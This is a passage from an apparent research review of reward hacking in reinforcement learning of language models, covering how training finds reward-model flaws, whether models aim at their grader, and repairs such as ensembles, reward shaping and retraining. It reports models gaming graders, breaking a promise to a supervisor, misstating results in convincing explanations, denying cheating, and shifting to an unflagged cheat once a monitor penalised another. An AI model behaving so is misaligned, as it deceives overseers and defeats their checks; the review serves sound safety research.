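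| Llama 8B, synthetic test | Gold reward model | 8% | 100% |
| Skywork 27B | People | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | People | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | People | 18% | 79% |

The attacking policy found different weaknesses in the three large reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. The ordinary policy in the synthetic test often still wrote good answers, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

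Reinforcement learning can therefore reach serious flaws in these reward models, even from an ordinary starting model. Training on the usual score mostly missed them because it does not reward an answer for being bad. The attacking policy only had to beat the starting model's average score, while an ordinary policy is trained toward ever higher scores, whether they come from real quality or from errors. In terms of the three tests for worst-case search, the attacker was rewarded for preferring errors, and that preference let it reach more of them.

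An experiment with weaker versions of the attack supports this reading. A stricter measure of success also required the gold score to be about two standard deviations below average. By this measure, the full attack succeeded 93 percent of the time on the training prompts. The rate fell to 16 percent when the two reward models had equal weight, which rewarded the policy less for low quality.

The comparison still somewhat favors the attacker. Bukharin and colleagues drew four attacks per prompt in the synthetic test and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most. The ordinary policies also trained for only 150 to 240 steps, and longer runs might have found more flaws. But the attack can miss any flaw that the two reward models share. The attacks can also be used to strengthen reward models, as a later section discusses.

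### More samples and longer runs

In these experiments, training found flaws much closer to the policy's usual outputs than a deliberate attack did. It exploited flaws that the policy already triggered fairly often, or could approach through changes that each raised the reward. None of the experiments shows ordinary training finding an isolated flaw in text very unlike anything the policy would write.

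Drawing more samples extends this reach only slowly. A thousand times as many answers will turn up outputs about 6.9 nats less likely, which makes no difference to a text 1,340 nats away. The extra samples can matter for flaws near the edge of what a policy samples. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited no family with an exposure below 1.92. Without seeding, it would have needed about 18,000 answers per step instead of 256 to reach that level, even with a judge that accepted every worthless answer. Chance also matters near the edge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers.

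Longer training could make a much bigger difference, because each update changes what the policy samples next and may bring new flaws within reach. Kwa and colleagues' policy came to produce absurd text this way. But however long training lasts, it won't find a flaw surrounded by low-scoring text.

Long runs may also favor worse flaws. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group's average, so only an answer that the judge accepts more often can spread. In three runs, an exploit whose exposure had been too low at the start replaced the first one by step 300. This brings training closer to a worst-case search, but only among answers that the policy still samples. In another run, the judge accepted the rival exploit more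 often, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the first exploit remained.

Developers can use exposure to check a policy and its judge before training, but the forecast has the same limits. If none of 4,000 sampled answers belongs to a known family, then with 95 percent confidence that family's exposure at 256 answers per step is at most about 0.19, which makes an early takeover by it unlikely. This bound does not cover families that nobody thought to look for, or exploits that the policy can reach only after training has changed it.

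## Whether trained policies aim at their grader

A policy aims at its grader if it uses a model of the grader to choose its answers. Such a policy might not need to find an exploit by chance before using it. Researchers disagree about how readily reinforcement learning produces this behavior, and they have only recently begun to measure it.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will mostly not seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is a reward optimizer if it would rather press the button itself than put the trash away.

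In a policy-gradient update, reward makes the agent's recent choices more or less likely in similar situations. A high reward strengthens whatever computations produced those choices. In a robot trained to put trash away, these computations recognize trash, grab it and find the bin. None of them has to represent reward, so strengthening them does not make the robot want reward. If the robot later learned that pressing a button would give it reward, it would have a reason not to press it, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

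Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward also favors agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want to reach red things. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but few people make that their main aim.

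Theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent manages. Turner points out that a person whose learning came with such a guarantee would be certain to travel across the world for a drug if it were rewarding enough. Real learners never try most actions, and reward cannot reinforce an action they never take.

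This argument shows that reward need not become a policy's goal, but it still might. Turner notes that if someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is therefore to already make some decisions for the sake of reward. How often the starting policy thinks about its grader affects whether it becomes a reward optimizer, just as its propensity for an exploit affects whether training finds the exploit.

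Language models are trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay does not analyze. Turner also mentions that a broad curriculum might favor thinking about reward, because such thinking can help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at mazes earns reward only in mazes. Developers now train pretrained models on a very wide range of tasks, so both conditions hold.

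### Systems that search

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without having it predict the consequences of its actions. Critics think this leaves out the most important cases because capable agents plan.

The critics' main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and where the search stops, a neural network estimates how good the position is. If the search were deep enough to reach the end of every game, actual results would replace the estimates, and the program would choose the move with the best result regardless of what the network had learned to favor. The critics therefore regard the network as a shortcut for a calculation whose target is reward. They add that such programs will give up pieces or territory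 when ahead to make a win safer, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

Turner disputes that even AlphaZero has reward as its target. In practice, its search relies on the network's estimates, which training may have tied to something that only correlated with reward in the past. Turner would accept that reward was the target if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

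Best-of-n searches directly for answers with a high reward, even if the policy that wrote them has no representation of a reward model. PPO and GRPO don't search this way. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers can plan, and it has to judge its plans by its own predictions of what will score well. Whether it can find a grader's flaws this way depends on whether it acts on those predictions and whether they are accurate.

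### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A policy that tries to get a high score from its grader and a policy that tries to do the task behave the same way whenever the grader rewards doing the task. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

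They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented blog posts, memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers Python programs that build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then solved programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

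gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Giving the grader and users opposite preferences removes an ambiguity. If the documents described only the grader's preferences, a model that wants to please users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them.

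When the prompt stated the grader's preference, models sometimes recognized the prompt as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This also gave the researchers a reason to leave the preference out.

The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted, perhaps because the original model already did.

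They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps between the grader and each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) grew in the grader's favor from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. However, the growth was clear on only two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

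Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and how many times higher the odds of breaking it were when the documents described a grader that rewards completion:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of odds |
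|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before it had seen any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion, so that belief did not create the dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewards honesty removed most of the dishonesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed.

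This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model aim more at its grader, and it counts against a broad reading of Turner's argument in which reward strengthens only skills for the task. It does not show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model might also follow the grader to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that adequately explained the results, but they cannot rule out that something else about the documents favored the grader. The grader in the coding documents was an automated code grader, so the experiment does not show how models treat a reward model trained on human preferences.

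An earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025) was closer to that case. According to Højmark and colleagues, it used similar documents to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then acted on those beliefs. They also exploited reward-model biases that training had never rewarded them for exploiting. A policy that knows of a flaw can therefore exploit it without sampling the exploit first. But the researchers supplied that knowledge, which a policy in ordinary training would have to learn or guess.

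### Cheating with and without aim

Cheating does not always seem to come from aiming at the grader. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without becoming much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

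A policy can also know about a flaw without using it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the flaws in about a quarter of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent. A test of what a policy knows about its grader could therefore badly overestimate how often it uses that knowledge.

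Some models apply what they are told about the reward in new situations. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm made it cheat successfully much more often on tasks where cheating was more harmful. Each prompt included the method for calculating the reward and enough information to work out whether cheating could succeed. However, the model learned this from examples of cheating, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning would produce the same behavior.

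### Thoughts about the grader

Models sometimes write about their graders while reasoning. On evaluations designed to bring this out, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model decides to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

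Written reasoning can also make cheating look more deliberate than it was. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes. Thaman says this suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that mistakes a shortcut for a fair solution may be reasoning only about the task.

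Researchers can look for signs of the grader in a model's internal activity as well. Højmark and colleagues summarize results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

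The steering result suggests that the model used its representation of the grader to earn reward during real training. This is not necessarily an exploit, because the representation could also help the model understand what a vague task requires, just as students may answer a question better by thinking about what the examiner wants.

### A policy that could not predict its grader

A policy may aim for high scores and still be unable to predict its grader well enough to find the flaws. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy could predict its scores. They built 72 simulated environments with rules from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote plans to get a high score under those rules. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, used instructions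 hidden from the policy to work out the consequences, and scored the outcome.

For 32 of the environments, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Training rediscovered 61 percent of these loopholes, compared with 54 percent for best-of-n with the same number of samples.

The policy could have earned these scores by exploiting quirks in the simulator instead of gaps in the regulations. To check, Liu and colleagues assembled 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt and came from the same stage of training, but only one had earned points. The researchers showed the policy each pair in both orders and asked it which plan the scoring system would rate higher.

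The policy chose correctly in 53.7 percent of the 882 calls, where guessing would give 50 percent. It picked the first plan 66.0 percent of the time when that plan was the successful one and 58.5 percent of the time when it was not. The order of the plans mattered much more than how they had scored.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy's discoveries did not come simply from exploiting the simulator's preferences. The test does make it less likely that the policy was aiming precisely at the simulator, since a policy can hardly choose plans by their predicted score if it cannot predict the score. However, the policy had written both plans in each pair. If it had already used everything it knew about the simulator to write them, it could not have predicted any remaining difference in score, even though it had aimed both plans at the simulator. Plans written by other models would have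 made a fairer test.

The training was also short, with only 60 plans per environment, so the policy had little chance to learn how the simulator tends to behave. Liu and colleagues' description of the test does not specify whether they questioned the trained policy or the model it started from. If they questioned the starting model, the result is not evidence about what the policy learned in training.

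The results from o3 and from this experiment are compatible, because a policy can aim at its grader and have very little information about it. Aiming at the grader helps a policy exploit only the flaws it can predict. A model trained on a lot of text about how people judge writing could easily predict that a judge might favor long or confident answers. It would be much less likely to predict that a judge accepts a lone colon as a correct solution, and even less likely to predict the near-random text that Kwa and colleagues found with a gradient attack.

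### Strong models on tests scored by programs

Most evidence about cheating by the strongest models comes from tasks where a program assigns the score. This evidence bears only indirectly on learned reward models, but some of it helps explain why the models cheat.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Højmark and colleagues report that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. A policy with no representation of its grader would have little reason to look for hidden tests, so this is good evidence that the model was aiming at its grader in that task. It is weaker evidence about the model's ultimate goal, because seeing the tests could also help a model that aimed only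 to finish the assigned task.

In many other cases, a model could cheat without any interest in the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the institute also found that the models often did not write out any reasoning about cheating. A model that looks up a published solution online, for example, may just be taking the easiest route to an answer.

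Changing models' instructions can help show why they cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent with a prompt that did not mention cheating and 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The drop may mean that models often cheat because nobody has told them which methods are allowed, but a model that cares only about passing would also stop if it believed that cheating meant failure. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to forbid a shortcut while making clear that the grader would still accept it.

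A larger study, Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closer to varying the grader's verdict alone. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and 94 percent of those that saw a cheat the grader had accepted cheated too. A model aiming at the grader should copy an accepted cheat and avoid a rejected one. But when Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly all agents copied it when it was labeled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". The verdict clearly affected the agents, but imitation seems to explain much of the copying.

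### Do stronger models cheat more?

Stronger models should be better at working out what a grader rewards, so aiming at the grader could become more of a problem as models improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues found that behavior sometimes changed abruptly as agents grew stronger, causing a sharp drop in true reward. This could happen without the agents aiming at their grader, because a stronger agent may be able to carry out a high-scoring strategy that was too difficult for a weaker one. Gao and colleagues saw no sign that the larger of their two policies was better at exploiting flaws.

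The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than most of their rivals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
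| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but they are precise enough to show that more capable models do not always cheat more, at least in tests like these. The tracker does not show why the rates differ, since the models differ in training as well as capability. Its definition of cheating is also broad. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using, which is harmful but not clearly an attempt to fool a grader.

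*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that exploit rates across 13 frontier models ranged from 0 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9 percent.

A policy that aims at its grader will not cheat while it believes that the grader punishes cheating, so a low cheating rate does not show that a policy isn't aiming at its grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

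The newer model cheated less with or without the line, but it was also more sensitive to what it was told about the test. We would expect this if the model aimed at its grader. But a model that didn't might also change its behavior if it took the line as a hint that the shortcut was unwanted. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations because it puts what the grader rewards in conflict with what the developer wants. peralice describes the results as tentative, and they come from a single task. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of evaluations limits what its tests show about the model's behavior elsewhere.

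Measured cheating rates also depend on how well the graders detect cheating. When peralice first skimmed the few runs in which Fable 5.2 had apparently cheated, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the explanations misstated the numbers used in the code.

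## What happens when the reward model is strengthened

The fifth premise of the argument is that developers cannot repair a learned reward as fast as training exploits it. Attempts to strengthen reward models test this premise. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 flaws that overrate answers by amounts spread evenly between 5 and 10 points, and developers fix all but ten, chosen at random. A worst-case search would still find a flaw that overrates answers by about 9.5 points, so the repair would hardly help. But if training could reach only three of the original flaws, because the policy never writes anything that would trigger the others, the repair would have a 97 percent chance of fixing all three.

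Partially repairing the reward model should therefore help almost not at all against a worst-case search, but much more against a search that stays close to the policy's usual outputs. After one flaw is repaired, training may also start exploiting another flaw it can reach.

### Combining several reward models

A fairly cheap repair is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the five models in an ensemble differ only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers tried three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree. Here is an invented example in which the multiple is one half:

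| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exploit of one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

The mean still prefers the exploit, although only one model overrates it. The two cautious rules prefer the good answer.

Gold reward did not decline with best-of-n under either cautious rule, even at n = 12,500. Final gold reward was up to 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75 percent higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Taking the mean did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

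With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, and quality fell.

An ensemble needs no new labels, but it has to score every answer five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared model, and reports less overoptimization than with a single scoring layer.

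### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only cancel errors that its members do not share. If the errors of k reward models each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of the k scores has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84 percent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 80 percent.

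Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the origins of an ensemble's members matter. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The accuracy of these 25 models varied little on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on the answers that best-of-n selected. Two reward models built on different pretrained models chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

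Separate pretraining made ensembles more useful. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with one of the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90 percent with one whose members were pretrained separately. With PPO, gold reward fell most often when training used a single reward model and least often when it used a separately pretrained ensemble. However, PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the comparison data, judged quality to have fallen in more cases than the larger reward model did. This supports the worry that a gold reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy will miss some of the decline in quality.

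Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the raters showed no clear preference for them. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so penalizing disagreement among them would not have helped.

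Eisenstein and colleagues think that optimization pushes answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They are less hopeful about ensembles than the earlier study was, perhaps because they used human comparisons. The earlier study took its labels from another reward model and added random mistakes, which are easier to average away than a bias throughout the dataset.

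Ensembles remove some of the reward model's exploitable errors, and training continues to exploit the rest. The remaining exploits are mostly ordinary features of text, such as lists and long summaries, that the policy could easily produce more of. A worst-case search would also have targeted errors common to all the ensemble members, but it would not have been limited to features this easy to produce.

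### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Taking the lowest of five scores is a crude way to prepare for the worst. A more general method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function within some distance of the learned one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They propose instead minimizing the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward function.

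Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reward model scores 3 and 2, and its errors on the two add up to at most 2 points. The table compares three policies:

| Probability of the higher-scoring answer | Lowest possible average reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who wants the best worst-case reward picks the first policy, which ignores the reward model's ranking, because an error does the most damage when it affects the answer the policy gives most often. A developer who wants the smallest worst-case regret picks the second, which still favors the higher-scoring answer but hedges against a mistake.

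Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, minimizing regret leads to true quality at least as high as maximizing the worst-case reward does. This guarantee is weak because an exploit is a case where the ranking is wrong. If the ranking were right, always giving the top-ranked answer would be better than either method.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters without a KL penalty and measured gold reward with a separate, stronger reward model. In practice, their method adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives. The basic version gives the bonus to one answer in each group. The full version spreads it over several answers and assumes larger errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five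 runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, basic | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, full | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Preparing for the worst possible reward gave much worse results than trusting the reward model completely. We would expect this if most of the errors this method guards against never come up in training. But this is one experiment with a very small policy, and the result depends on the size of the assumed errors.

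The full regret method improved the peak by 13 percent over GRPO, but Wang and colleagues used the stronger reward model to estimate the size of the errors and choose the method's settings. A developer without such a model would have to guess or pay for human judgements. They also note that every method can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far, so minimizing regret raises the peak and may delay it, but does not remove the decline that follows.

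Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO here, but in the earlier study, cautious ensembles matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty. How much an ensemble helps evidently depends a lot on the setup.

### Limiting how much an answer can earn

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change how its scores enter training. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. They use

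shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score))),

where the reference score is the reward model's score for an ordinary answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer would be preferred to the reference answer. An answer that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above it earns 0.998. Raising the score from 6 to 20 points above the reference adds only about 0.002, so the policy has almost no reason to pursue extreme scores.

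Combined with a KL penalty, the limit keeps sufficiently rare exploits from becoming as common as ordinary answers. An exploit that starts out k nats less likely than an ordinary answer needs β × k more reward to become equally common, and no answer can earn more than one point of shaped reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy therefore gives an exploit less often than an ordinary answer if the exploit started out more than 10 nats less likely, however highly the reward model scores it. A bounded reward also cannot be heavy-tailed, so the constructions by Kwa and colleagues no longer work.

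Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on two preference datasets. Their method, which requires no additional labels, resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least five percentage points higher than those of the alternatives they tested.

The repair does not correct the reward model's ranking. An exploit that scored higher than a good answer still does after reshaping, so best-of-n would select the same answers as before. The repair also largely leaves alone common exploits that earn a modest bonus, such as slightly longer answers. Some versions of GRPO partly undo the limit because they divide the advantages by the spread of rewards within a group. When all the rewards in a group are close to the limit, this division turns tiny differences between them into large advantages.

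### Training the reward model on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies to attack reward models, then used the attacks to strengthen the models. They added pairs to the comparison data in which an ordinary answer was preferred to an attacking one, and retrained the reward model. Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before quality fell. Zhao and colleagues similarly repaired the judge that accepted empty answers by training it on truncated solutions.

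This result is surprising because ordinary training had mostly failed to find the flaws that the attacker exposed. Fixing flaws that training never reaches should not change how training turns out. The repaired reward model must therefore have become more reliable on other answers too, probably ones with milder versions of the same faults. If so, partial repairs can help more than the number of flaws they directly fix would suggest.

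The method needs no new human labels, but the attack misses flaws that its two reward models share. If both overrate long lists, for example, the retrained reward model will still overrate them. Being able to train three times as long also only delays the problem, although that may be enough for a developer who would have stopped earlier anyway.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Collecting new comparisons on what the policy currently writes addresses shared errors more directly, because people can mark down an exploit that every reward model likes. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps. They assumed that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d = √KL covered in each round add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

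gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. If α is three times β, gold reward with a single reward model peaks at d = 7.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds would make the gain 2.4 times as large. If the policy instead continued to the peak in every round, the total gain would be four times as large, but the KL divergence would be sixteen times as large.

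Those figures can't hold over many rounds, because the assumptions imply that the tenth round improves the policy as much as the first, even though the policy has less and less room to improve. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test the assumptions. They also pointed out that retraining would not reduce the part of the gap between proxy and gold reward that they attribute to noise, because the noise affects α rather than β.

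Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a benchmark with simulated human feedback. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, which is evidence against the fifth premise. But the gains also shrank, contrary to the assumption of constant coefficients. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Rounds that continued from an earlier policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

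Retraining needs the most labels, because every round requires comparisons of new answers. It also corrects only the flaws that labelers notice. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved of more wrong answers after reinforcement learning than before, so another round of labels from the same people under the same time limits could have made the reward model worse.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

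In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the reward model up to date without paying for labels. They describe a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologize persistently, the reward rose, and the run collapsed. Because the reward model was fixed throughout, nothing in the training could correct the mistake.

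The R2M method gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes internally as it processes an answer. The researchers had found that these differ between exploits and normal answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers, but 0.45 between the two kinds. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the scoring layer and a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer, so it adds little computation.

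The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Training | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 2,186 |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 2,150 |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% | 2,276 |
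| R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 |

Replacing the hidden states with noise made the result worse than with a fixed reward model, so the hidden states clearly contributed something. R2M also produced shorter answers than the fixed reward model did, so its advantage did not come from exploiting a preference for length. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from GPT-4.

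It is less clear whether R2M can correct a mistake like the one about apologies. For each update, it treats the answer in a group that the reward model scores highest as preferred and the one scored lowest as rejected. If apologies already get the highest scores, the update trains the reward model to favor them even more. Another part of the training objective pushes the scores within a group further apart, which would make such a mistake more harmful. The hidden states may show that the policy's answers have changed, but not whether people would like the change.

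Huang and colleagues also prove that the upper limit on reward error is lower for R2M than for an ordinary reward model. R2M's actual error may not be lower, since the ordinary model's error could be far below its limit. The policies trained with R2M moved further from the starting model than the others and still did better, which is encouraging. To tell whether R2M prevents the decline in quality or only delays it, researchers would need to continue training until a gold reward falls.

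### When a penalty moves the cheating elsewhere

In the clearest case where fixing one flaw led a model to exploit another, the grader was a program. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also writes the code that tests its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number is used only once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. A monitor flagged every case of the first kind and none of the others.

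Without a monitor, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalized attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26 percent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

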